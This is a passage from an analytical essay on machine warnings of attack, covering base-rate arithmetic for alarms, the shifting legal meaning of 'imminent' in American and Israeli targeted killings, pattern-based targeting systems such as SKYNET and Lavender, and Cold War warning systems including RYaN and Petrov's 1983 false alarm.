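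The same study contains some false alarms. After strikes damaged Iran's Natanz nuclear site, the models gave an average 82 percent chance that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments, but Iran had not withdrawn by the time of writing. Overall, the models predicted economic consequences better than political signals or whether the war would spread. Newer models would probably do better, but they would need testing on many crises, including ones that ended peacefully.

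### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Suppose that attacks between two hostile states come in 1 of every 1,000 months, and that a system catches 95 percent of them but raises a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet months. Over 100,000 months, the system would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms in the 99,900 quiet months. Since 95 of the 1,094 alarms would be real, the chance of attack after an alarm would be about 9 percent.

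In general, if *p* is the chance of attack before the alarm, *s* is the share of attacks that the system catches and *f* is the share of quiet months with a false alarm, then:

*P*(attack, given an alarm) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching more attacks would barely make the alarms more reliable. Even if the system caught every attack, only 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For an alarm to mean a 90 percent chance of attack, there must be nine real alarms for every false one. With 95 real alarms, the system would have to raise fewer than 11 false ones in 99,900 quiet months, or about one every 9,500 months. That is one in nearly 800 years, so nobody could confirm such a rate by watching one rival.

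The same system's alarms are much more likely to be right in a crisis. If the chance of an attack this month is already 10 percent, an alarm raises it to 91 percent. This is the best argument for machine warnings, since governments seldom think about striking first when relations are calm.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | False alarms in quiet months | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
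| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | about 1 in 9,500 | 90 percent |
| 10 percent | 1 percent | 91 percent |
| 10 percent | 30 percent | 26 percent |

The crisis figure depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, as the last row shows. A rate measured in peacetime may not hold in a crisis, because rivals who have no intention of attacking also move troops, cancel leave and put aircraft on alert. If the alarm goes off in 30 percent of the crisis months that end without an attack, an alarm means only a 26 percent chance of attack. Officials may also count the same evidence twice, as American analysts did with Curveball's reports about Iraq. If officials put the chance of attack at 10 percent because they had seen the troops, and the software raised the alarm because it had detected the same troops, the alarm should hardly change their estimate.

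A system that gives a probability instead of an alarm can take the base rate into account. But the usual scores are poor at detecting miscalibration for rare events. Suppose the real risk is 0.1 percent a month and a forecaster always says 1 percent, which is ten times too high. The error worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The gap on ForecastBench between superforecasters and the best models in late 2025 was about 200 times as large. A system could therefore match the superforecasters' score and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the risk of war in an ordinary month.

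Tournaments may encourage this kind of error. The Metaculus synthesis found that 38 percent of winning bots in one season capped their most extreme predictions, since one confident mistake can wipe out months of gains. Capping is sensible in a tournament, but a bot that never goes below 1 percent cannot forecast a risk of 0.1 percent.

### Why skill at other forecasts may not carry over

Models have very few attacks to learn from. If developers collected 50 years of data on ten pairs of hostile states, they would have 6,000 months of data and, at 1 attack per 1,000 months, about six attacks. A model with dozens of inputs can find many patterns that fit six cases by chance. Deeks and colleagues add that older records are often not in electronic form, and they leave open whether enough accurate historical data exists. Developers could add civil wars and border clashes to get more cases, but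 the model might then learn to predict those instead.

Circumstances also change, so a pattern from wars that began with tank columns may not fit a war that begins with drones or a cyber operation. Language models have an advantage here because they can process written reports of what has changed. In the study by Li and colleagues, several models correctly treated Iran's restrained response in June 2025 as a poor guide to what it would do in 2026. But the models need current information. On a benchmark cited in the Metaculus synthesis, models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 percent over four years as their training data aged.

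Bluffs make attacks harder to predict. In spring 2021 Russia massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then announced a withdrawal. A system that predicted an invasion within 30 days during that build-up would have raised a false alarm. Less than a year later, Russia invaded after a similar build-up. More data on troop numbers would not have distinguished the two cases, particularly if Russia's leaders had not yet decided in spring 2021 whether to invade.

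Some governments also deceive their rivals. Before attacking Israel in October 1973, Egypt held repeated exercises along the Suez Canal, so that its real preparations looked like another exercise. Software that learns what is normal is vulnerable to this tactic, since an attacker can repeat an exercise until it becomes normal. A rival who knows someone is counting cars can also leave the car park full or bring staff in by bus.

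Language models that rely on news can be deceived in a different way, by encouraging stories. In the test on Iran, reports of progress in the nuclear talks appeared the day before the attack. GPT-5.4 gave a 75 percent chance of American strikes, but also a 60 percent chance that the United States would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. The talks misled some of the models, whether or not anyone meant them to. A state that wanted to fool such a system could easily plant similar stories.

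Finally, a warning can help prevent the attack it predicts. VanHerck wanted to use early alerts to phone the other side, send public messages or move forces as a deterrent. If this prevents an attack, the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Training the next version of the system on those records may teach it that the build-up was harmless. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because their warnings do not change the weather.

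### Attacks that leave traces

Large invasions are harder to hide than they used to be. An army needs fuel, ammunition, field hospitals and bridging equipment, and has to bring them close to the border. Before February 2022, commercial satellites photographed Russian camps around Ukraine, and people posted videos of military trains online. The American government warned of an invasion for months, and by mid-February it was saying publicly that one could begin any day. Machine forecasts could plausibly do well in cases like this, because there is a lot of data, the prior probability of an attack is high, and software can watch far more sites than analysts can.

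But the American government also had secret intelligence about Russian plans. The pictures showed that Russia could attack, yet French and German officials could see much the same build-up and still doubted that it would invade. Ukraine's own government also doubted it until very late.

The airfield case is more like Ukraine than a surprise attack in peacetime, since the rival's troops are already at the border. A 90 percent forecast there could be sound, but it would give little information about timing. If the attack is equally likely on each of the 30 days, there is a 21 percent chance that it comes within the first week and a 3 percent chance that it comes tomorrow.

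## How did targeted killing change the meaning of "imminent"?

Governments have far more practice predicting which people are dangerous than predicting wars. Since 2001 the United States and Israel have carried out many targeted killings, in which a state deliberately kills a specific person who is not in its custody. American officials have often justified these killings by calling the person an "imminent" threat, usually without being able to say when or where he would attack. According to leaked documents and press reports, both countries have used software to identify suspects.

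### Three legal questions about one killing

A targeted killing abroad can raise three separate legal questions, and imminence plays a different part in each.

| Question | Body of law | Does imminence matter? |
|---|---|---|
| May the state use force on another country's territory? | UN Charter and customary law on force | Yes, if no armed attack has begun and neither that country's consent nor the Security Council allows the strike |
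| May soldiers target this person in an existing armed conflict? | Law of armed conflict | No. Enemy soldiers are targets even when asleep, and civilians are targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting |
| Does the killing violate the person's right to life? | Human rights law | Yes, outside armed conflict, where officials may kill only to protect life when nothing less would work |

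In the first row, "imminent" describes an armed attack on a state, while in the last it describes a danger to somebody's life, which could come from one man with a gun. A government that treats these questions as one can make a hard case look easy. Being at war with al-Qaeda may make one of its commanders a lawful target, but it does not by itself entitle the United States to bomb the country where he is hiding. The ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* makes a related complaint that the American government has used rules meant for war to permit killings that other law forbids.

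### The white paper

In September 2011 an American drone reportedly killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and alleged al-Qaeda leader, in Yemen. In February 2013 NBC News obtained an unsigned government paper on such killings (Crook, 2013, *U.S. Department of Justice 'White Paper' addresses legal basis*). The Justice Department then released what seems to be the same text, dated November 2011.

In this document, the Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), government lawyers set three conditions for killing a citizen abroad who is a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or an allied force. A high-level official must have determined that he poses an imminent threat of violent attack, capture must be infeasible, and the operation must follow the law of war. But the lawyers added that an "imminent" threat did not require "clear evidence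 that a specific attack" would happen in the immediate future. Their argument went as follows:

1. Some members of al-Qaeda plot against the United States continually.
2. They would attack regularly if they were able to.
3. The government may not know about every plot, so it cannot be confident that no attack is about to happen.
4. It may therefore have only a limited window in which to strike with a good chance of success and less risk of American casualties.

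The third step treats the government's ignorance of a plot as a reason for killing. American analysts reasoned similarly about Iraq when they took failed searches as a sign that weapons were well hidden. The argument is better here, because the man is supposed to be a known plotter, whereas the dispute over Iraq was about whether the weapons existed at all. But it is still nearly impossible to refute, because the threat may be imminent even if the government finds no plot.

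The lawyers also said that if a suspect had recently been involved in activities that posed an imminent threat, and nothing suggested that he had renounced them, his part in al-Qaeda's campaign would support the conclusion that he was still an imminent threat. The limited window affects two of the three conditions, because it helps make the threat imminent and makes capture infeasible if soldiers could not seize the man before it closed.

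Dixon Osburn of Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, objected in a statement quoted by Courthouse News that international law requires a threat to be both specific and in the near future, and that the department required neither. His objection is correct about the strict view of imminence but omits the long dispute over other views.

The paper is weaker evidence about Article 51 than people sometimes assume. The lawyers discussed imminence mainly to show that the killing would respect the citizen's constitutional right to due process. They also relied on an existing armed conflict with al-Qaeda, in which the law of war permits killing enemy fighters even when they are not about to attack. They wrote only about senior leaders and did not try to set minimum requirements.

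### "Continuing, imminent"

The Obama administration applied a similar idea to foreigners in May 2013. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) allowed officials to kill an identified person outside "areas of active hostilities" only if his activities posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". The two adjectives fit together badly in ordinary English, because something imminent soon either happens or doesn't. Officials reviewed the people on the approved list once a year, so a person could remain classed as an imminent threat for twelve months without attacking anyone.

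The guidance also required officials to conclude that capture was infeasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed. They needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. The "near certainty" requirement gave the policy a reputation for rigour, but it did not apply to the judgement that the target posed a threat. For that, senior officials needed only to "conclude with confidence" that the person met the standard, taking account of credible information against it. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) pointed out that the document did not reveal what kind of intelligence such a decision needed.

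Officials could also be wrong when they were nearly certain. In January 2015 an American drone hit an al-Qaeda compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan and killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House later said that officials had been nearly certain no civilians were there. They had targeted the compound without knowing exactly who was in it. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that Obama had secretly exempted strikes in Pakistan from the imminent-threat requirement.

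Later presidents kept the phrase "continuing, imminent threat" but changed who had to pose it.

| Rules | Who has to pose the threat | Way around the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The individual or other target | The president could approve exceptions |
| 2017, in force again since January 2025 | The terrorist group | The group is engaged in "ongoing hostilities" against the United States |
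| 2022 | The named individual | The president could approve an unnamed target if the strike would materially reduce the group's threat |

Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), once a group qualifies, officials no longer have to show that the particular person they kill poses a near-term threat to anyone. A footnote adds that a proposal need not distinguish identified, high-value targets from others.

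In 2022, Joe Biden's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* returned to individual targets, requiring the president's approval for each named person. It still allowed agencies to defend people "threatened with an imminent attack". The memorandum thus used "imminent" in its ordinary sense on one page and in the looser sense on others.

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive widening the range of people commanders could target. Trump threatened to find and kill those who hurt Americans "or are planning to" in his foreword to a new counterterrorism strategy in May 2026, quoted in Army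 Times' *White House casts cartels, jihadists and left-wing extremists as significant and pervasive* (2026).

Since September 2025 the American military has also killed people on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, saying they worked for drug-trafficking groups that the government had designated as terrorist. In its 2026 report the White House claims self-defence for these strikes, on the grounds that the groups have "poisoned countless American lives" and threaten American interests. It does not identify any attack or say that one was imminent. In December 2026 Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, was still calling the strikes extrajudicial killings of civilians. Her *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) urges Congress to end them through the annual defence bill.

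Some recent strikes avoid part of the problem. In May 2026 the United States and Nigeria jointly killed Abu-Bilal al-Minuki, the Islamic State group's second-in-command, according to the Atlantic Council's *The future of US counterterrorism* (2026). If Nigeria consented, the United States did not need a right of self-defence to use force there, but the other two questions remained.

### The Israeli judgment of 2006

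Israel's Supreme Court had already ruled on targeted killing without using imminence as the test. In *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel* (December 2006), it held that Israel was in a continuous armed conflict with Palestinian terrorist organisations. It treated the organisations' members as civilians, who lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

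The words "for such time" caused most of the difficulty. Somebody who fights once and then leaves regains protection, but somebody who joins an organisation and takes part in a chain of attacks does not regain it between them, because the judges regarded resting as preparation for the next attack. Planners and recruiters count as direct participants, but people who only sell food or give money do not.

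This is close to the American idea of a continuing threat, but the judges attached four conditions to it:

- The army needs "well based, strong and convincing" information about the person's identity and activity. It bears a heavy burden of proof and must verify carefully if in doubt.
- It may not kill a person whom it could stop by less harmful means. Soldiers should arrest him if they can do so without too great a risk to their lives.
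- After the attack, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person, and the state should compensate innocent victims where appropriate.
- The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate to the military advantage.

None of these conditions specifies how probable a future attack must be. But the third provides a way to discover at least some mistakes, which preemptive force generally lacks. Investigators can learn whether the dead man was who the army thought he was and whether he had committed the acts alleged in the file, though not whether he would have attacked next month.

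Lawyers for both governments had argued that courts should stay out. The Israeli judges rejected this argument, although they would ask only whether a reasonable commander could have made the military decision. The Department of Justice white paper objected that courts would have to supervise "inherently predictive judgments" by the president and his advisers. But independent review would be most useful for predictions that nobody outside the government may examine.

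### The killing of Qasem Soleimani

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike killed General Qasem Soleimani and nine other people near Baghdad's airport. Soleimani led the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that works with armed groups abroad. He was a senior state official rather than a fugitive in a hidden network, and he was visiting Iraq, which had not consented to the strike.

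The official account kept changing. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, said Soleimani had been plotting imminent attacks, but that "we don't know precisely when and we don't know precisely where". Trump said he believed the targets would have been four American embassies. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, said two days later that he had seen no specific evidence about four embassies. Trump then wrote that it didn't really matter whether the threat was imminent, because of Soleimani's "horrible past".

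The administration's formal justifications relied more on past attacks. According to the International Bar Association's *UN report*, it told Congress that the attacks before 3 January were enough to justify the strike, regardless of any threat of more. In its letter to the Security Council, it mentioned only leaders of the Revolutionary Guards, not Soleimani himself.

A rocket attack in Iraq in late December had killed an American contractor, and the United States blamed an Iran-backed militia. But that attack was over, so the United States still had to point to a continuing campaign or to another attack about to happen.

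Agnès Callamard, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, examined Soleimani's killing in a report that summer. Rapporteurs are independent experts, and their findings are not legally binding. The United States had cited an "escalating series of armed attacks", but Callamard found that the attacks were separate, unrelated in time or target, and included "not even one ongoing attack", according to the summary in JURIST's *UN rights investigator says US assassination of Soleimani violated international law* (2020). On the evidence the United States had provided, she concluded that the strike was an arbitrary killing under human rights law. She also found that it violated Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, for lack of evidence of "an ongoing or imminent attack", as quoted in Lawfare's *U.N. Special Rapporteur Release Report on Drone Strikes and Soleimani Killing*.

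A critic writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, complained that Callamard treated non-binding comments by a UN committee as law and that she had tweeted a condemnation of the strike within hours. Both complaints bear mostly on the human rights finding. They do little to support the claim of self-defence, because the government using force has to supply the evidence, and the United States never published evidence of a particular imminent attack.

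If the United States and Iran were already in an armed conflict, Soleimani's rank as an Iranian general would probably have made him a lawful target. But that would not have settled whether the United States could lawfully use force in Iraq. According to Dawn's *UN expert deems US drone strike on Iran's Soleimani an 'unlawful' killing*, Callamard called the strike the first known case of a state invoking self-defence for an attack on another state's official in a third country.

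### Killing by pattern

In all these cases officials claimed to know something about the person they targeted, but in signature strikes they often did not know his name. The CIA used these strikes heavily in Pakistan from 2008, aiming at people who behaved like militants, such as armed men gathering at a suspected training camp. Some State Department officials thought the criteria were too loose. They joked that the CIA took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp, the New York Times reported in 2012.

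A pattern of behaviour can be good evidence. If men load mortars onto a truck and drive towards a base, observers can recognise the threat without knowing who the men are. A pattern is weaker evidence when innocent people behave in the same way, which is much more common with phone calls and car journeys than with mortars.

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul's airport, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. They saw the driver stop at a building they linked to the Islamic State group and load containers. The military fired a missile and announced it had removed an imminent threat to the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been carrying water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. An Air Force inquiry partly blamed confirmation bias.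 The military admitted the mistake only after reporters had found his family and employer, and most places where drones strike are much harder for reporters to reach.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications, built a program called SKYNET to find people who carried messages for al-Qaeda. It searched the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for patterns in who called whom, when, and where the phones travelled. Edward Snowden leaked slides about the program, which journalists published in 2015.

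The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. Its analysts trained the software on some of them and tested whether it could pick out another from a sample of about 100,000 ordinary users. When they set the threshold so that it missed half the couriers, an early version wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of ordinary users, and a better one 0.008 percent. Both rates sound tiny, but the base rate of couriers is tinier. Suppose there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million people, so that the software would find 500:

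| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are couriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 percent | about 99,000 | 0.5 percent |
| 0.008 percent | about 4,400 | 10 percent |

The figure of 1,000 couriers is an assumption. If there were 100, about 1 percent of the people the better version flagged would be couriers. The error rates are also uncertain, because a test on seven people is weak evidence of how other couriers behave.

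Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, received one of the highest scores. He travelled to meet militants because he interviewed them as a journalist. The software detected a real pattern in his phone records but could not identify the reason for it.

Nobody outside the government knows whether SKYNET's scores ever led to a strike. The slides don't show that the program killed thousands of innocent people, though some news coverage came close to saying so. Finding a courier can be useful because he may lead analysts to somebody more important, and tracking 4,400 innocent people's phones is a much smaller wrong than killing them. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which is good evidence that phone records contributed to strikes, but not that SKYNET did.

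In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel had used a system called Lavender to help choose whom to kill. They reported that it rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

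The reported 10 percent error rate is the share of marked people who were not militants, so it already reflects the base rate and is not comparable with SKYNET's rates. If the sample was representative of all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. The true figure could be higher if the checkers relied on the same intelligence as the software, or if officers later lowered the score needed to mark someone. The sources also described the army as unsure whom to count as a militant, and no test can establish a fixed error rate when that definition keeps changing.

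The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records. If the officers' account is accurate, a 20-second check is very hard to reconcile with the Israeli court's demand for thoroughly verified information.

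Both programs estimated whether a person belonged to a group, and neither is reported to have forecast an attack. In an armed conflict, membership can be enough to make a fighter a target, so the software did not have to predict what he was about to do.

### From individuals to states

The Bush administration applied the looser meaning of "imminent" to both terrorists and states in 2002, nine years before the white paper, so it did not simply start with terrorists and spread to states. Targeted killing added years of routine use, in which officials got used to acting without a date, a place or a specific plot, and to treating a person's past as proof of his intentions.

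Officials and lawyers then made the same kinds of argument about Iran. Pompeo's defence of the Soleimani strike closely resembled the white paper's reasoning. Lawyers who defended the attacks of 2025 and 2026 relied on the Bethlehem Principles and Egan's speech, both written with armed groups in mind. The White House's 2026 report defends the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as collective self-defence and never mentions imminence. These arguments are now used to justify force against states, but there is little sign that most other governments accept that use.

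Defenders of the looser meaning reply that a hidden network offers very few chances to act. The Department of Justice pointed to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A government that has to wait until preparations are complete may learn of them only when the attack happens. A commander whose location is known today may disappear tomorrow, and waiting may mean striking him in a crowded town instead of on an empty road.

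This is a serious argument, and a fixed number of days is probably a poor test for a small group that has already attacked and that no local government will arrest. But a fleeting chance to kill someone bears on necessity and is not evidence that he is about to attack, which a government still has to show separately. The white paper relies heavily on that chance to show that an attack is imminent.

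The argument is also weaker when the target is a state, which other governments can inspect, threaten or bargain with. Some of a state's weapons, like a fugitive, may move before they can be struck, such as mobile missile launchers or the aircraft in the airfield case, which may disperse next week. But bombing the wrong country can start a war, which would harm far more people than killing the wrong man on a road in Yemen, though that is a terrible wrong to him and his family.

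## How do people and AI models act on machine warnings of attack?

Officials have had machine warnings of attack for decades. They have acted on a few false ones, going at least as far as starting the engines of nuclear bombers, and they have explained away signs of a real attack. The fullest record of how a government supplied data to such a system and interpreted its output comes from the Soviet Union. In the 1980s its main intelligence service, the KGB, tried to detect preparations for an American nuclear strike through a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

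### What RYaN measured

Most of the detail about RYaN's computer comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released it with many deletions in 2015. The review uses the name RYaN for both a computer model of the balance of power and a worldwide search for signs of an attack.

According to the board, KGB specialists developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It combined 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept the data current, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month. The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100.

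| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior to the United States |

These scores did not forecast an attack. KGB analysts linked them to war only by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively stronger, and they had no past cases to test that assumption on. Even a perfect measure of Soviet strength would have given no information about whether American leaders wanted a war.

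The board's report is unclear about what would have happened if the score had fallen below 40. According to one partly deleted passage, the Soviet Union would have launched a preemptive attack within a few weeks. But the board also found that the model apparently had no connection to military plans, and it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model. A strike prompted by a score of 39 would have been preventive force, since a ratio of strength does not show that anyone is about to attack.

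The board suspected that such a number appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They also remembered June 1941, when Germany's invasion surprised the Soviet Union despite many warnings. Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a CIA study, names that memory as an influence on RYaN. Fear of repeating an old mistake also affected the American analysts who misjudged Iraq in 2002.

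### 292 signs of war

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made it their top priority to give warning of such an attack. A February 1983 directive to KGB stations in NATO countries estimated that the attack would come seven to ten days after a preliminary political decision. Officers therefore had to look for traces of the decision as well as for missiles and bombers.

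The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists the traces they were supposed to find. They include:

- an unusually large number of official cars parked at the White House;
- officials suddenly leaving receptions, dinners and balls at the same time;
- former presidents arriving in Washington;
- nuclear missile submarines leaving port in a hurry;
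- crews fitting nuclear bombs to aircraft that are not normally on alert;
- the order to launch.

The first of these could mean a budget crisis, and the last would have been excellent evidence but would have come rather late. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the most detailed criticism of the usual story about RYaN, describes other items, including blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock and museums closing to move their artefacts.

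A long list of weak indicators produces alarming reports even in peacetime. The KGB and its allies eventually settled on 292 indicators. If each one turned up by chance in 5 percent of quiet weeks, an average quiet week would contain about 15 of them (292 × 0.05 = 14.6). An analyst would need to know that 15 was normal before treating 20 as a warning. One military exercise can also set off dozens of indicators at once, so they are not independent.

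Some KGB officials understood part of the problem. Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded a visit by the KGB general Lev Shapkin in a memorandum, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984). Shapkin pointed out that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might not require all the preparations on the list. He wanted to include only signs that were indispensable to an attack, and he warned against being deceived by the number of other signs. The list still had 292 entries in May 1986. East German intelligence thought it could cover 226 of them to some degree, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

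### Reporting signs that nobody believed

The pressure on officers abroad to report did more damage than the length of the list. From February 1983, the KGB's stations in NATO countries had to report on RYaN every two weeks, whether or not they had learned anything. The political officers working on it in London sent material even though none of them thought an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken.

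In March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a top-priority report "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on the list, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

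The KGB sent such reports without naming specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from secret intelligence. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports worried them further. Better software in Moscow could not have fixed this, because the officers had already left their own doubts out of the data.

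The officers' scepticism was the most useful information the London station had, but the reporting system gave them no way to report it. Moscow would have learned more from their estimates of how likely an attack was than it did from the blood drive.

### Did RYaN nearly start a war?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version used new release procedures and simulated each step from normal readiness to general alert. Some American crews taxied aircraft carrying realistic dummy warheads out of their hangars.

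Schaefer and colleagues point out that this would have matched several items on the RYaN list, such as protective gear against chemical weapons and changes in military communications. In response, the Soviet Union suspended most flights by some of its air forces from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat, and moved nuclear weapons to units by helicopter. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, report that fighter-bombers in East Germany stood on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded.

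American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. The board thought this conclusion was far too confident. It judged that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for a real attack, though it admitted the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It also noted that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years getting the board's review released, said the review showed the war scare was real.

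Simon Miles, a historian who used East German, Czechoslovak and some Russian archives, disagrees. He argues that RYaN was a research project in 1983 and that nobody would have trusted it as a reason to launch missiles. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken" about the programme. Wolf later called RYaN a burdensome waste of time. A senior party official observed that American computers had mistaken geese for missiles, and thought Soviet computers deserved similar suspicion.

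The direct link between RYaN and Able Archer also depends heavily on one witness, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He remembered urgent telegrams arriving on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Miles found no document confirming his account, and the memoirs of senior Soviet officials do not mention the exercise. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, considers the claim that RYaN played a central role in the crisis "probably wrong".

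Miles is persuasive about the computer, but there is other evidence of Soviet fear. Commanders who distrusted NATO could put pilots and ground crews on alert without RYaN. According to History News Network, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, publicly acknowledged on 19 November that it was difficult to tell a NATO exercise from an attack. The Soviets were also searching for signs of an attack in 1983, even if the software for analysing them was not ready. Andropov may have been less frightened than his speeches suggested. Two months after warning his officers of a first strike, he told the head of East German state security that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war".

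So RYaN is poor evidence that a computer almost started a nuclear war, but much better evidence of how an institution affects the data it feeds a warning system. *Forecasting Nuclear War* also slightly overstates the evidence when it says Shapkin and Wolf were clearly worried that false warnings would lead to a preemptive Soviet strike. Wolf's note records their worry about misleading signs but doesn't mention such a strike.

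American restraint also helped. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and recommended against raising the American alert level in response. The board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but out of "instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that the Soviet Union might be afraid.

### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

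RYaN's indicators were supposed to give days of warning. Radars and satellites that detect missiles in flight give minutes, and they have produced several false alarms.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike. A technician had put a training tape into a live computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The simulated attack was designed to be convincing, but relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and radar station crews reported seeing no missiles. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces had meanwhile gone on full alert and that an airborne command post had taken off.

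On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Different command centres saw different numbers of missiles at different times, a good reason to doubt the warning. The same thing happened three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, notes that officers contained this alarm at a lower level than the one on 3 June, though some bomber crews still started their engines.

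One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call Carter when he learned it was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the alarm to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

The quicker reaction on 6 June came from experience, but repeated false alarms also make people more likely to ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, worried at the time that officials were complacent in handling false alerts. An operator who has seen five false alarms and no attacks has good reason to doubt the next warning, and will doubt it just as much if it is real.

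In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged within about five minutes that it was false. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov had been trained to expect a massive attack, and five missiles were far too few for one, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). He also distrusted the new satellites. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* notes that the system had already alerted the general staff automatically. His superiors might have doubted the alert too, so he may not have been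 the only person between the computer and a nuclear war, though some accounts describe him that way.

Petrov doubted the warning mainly because of a theory about American strategy, which the satellites could not supply and which could have been wrong. Soviet planners feared a small, fast strike on Moscow that would kill the leaders before they could order a response, and such an attack might have begun with only a few missiles. Petrov later admitted that his judgement was partly a guess. The radar was a better safeguard because it used different equipment, in which sunlight would not have caused the same error.

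No one in these cases had to decide whether to strike before an enemy launched. The systems reported attacks supposedly under way, so a second sensor could check the reports within minutes. A forecast that a rival will attack within 30 days can't be checked this way, although it leaves more time to look for other evidence.

### A warning that Israel dismissed

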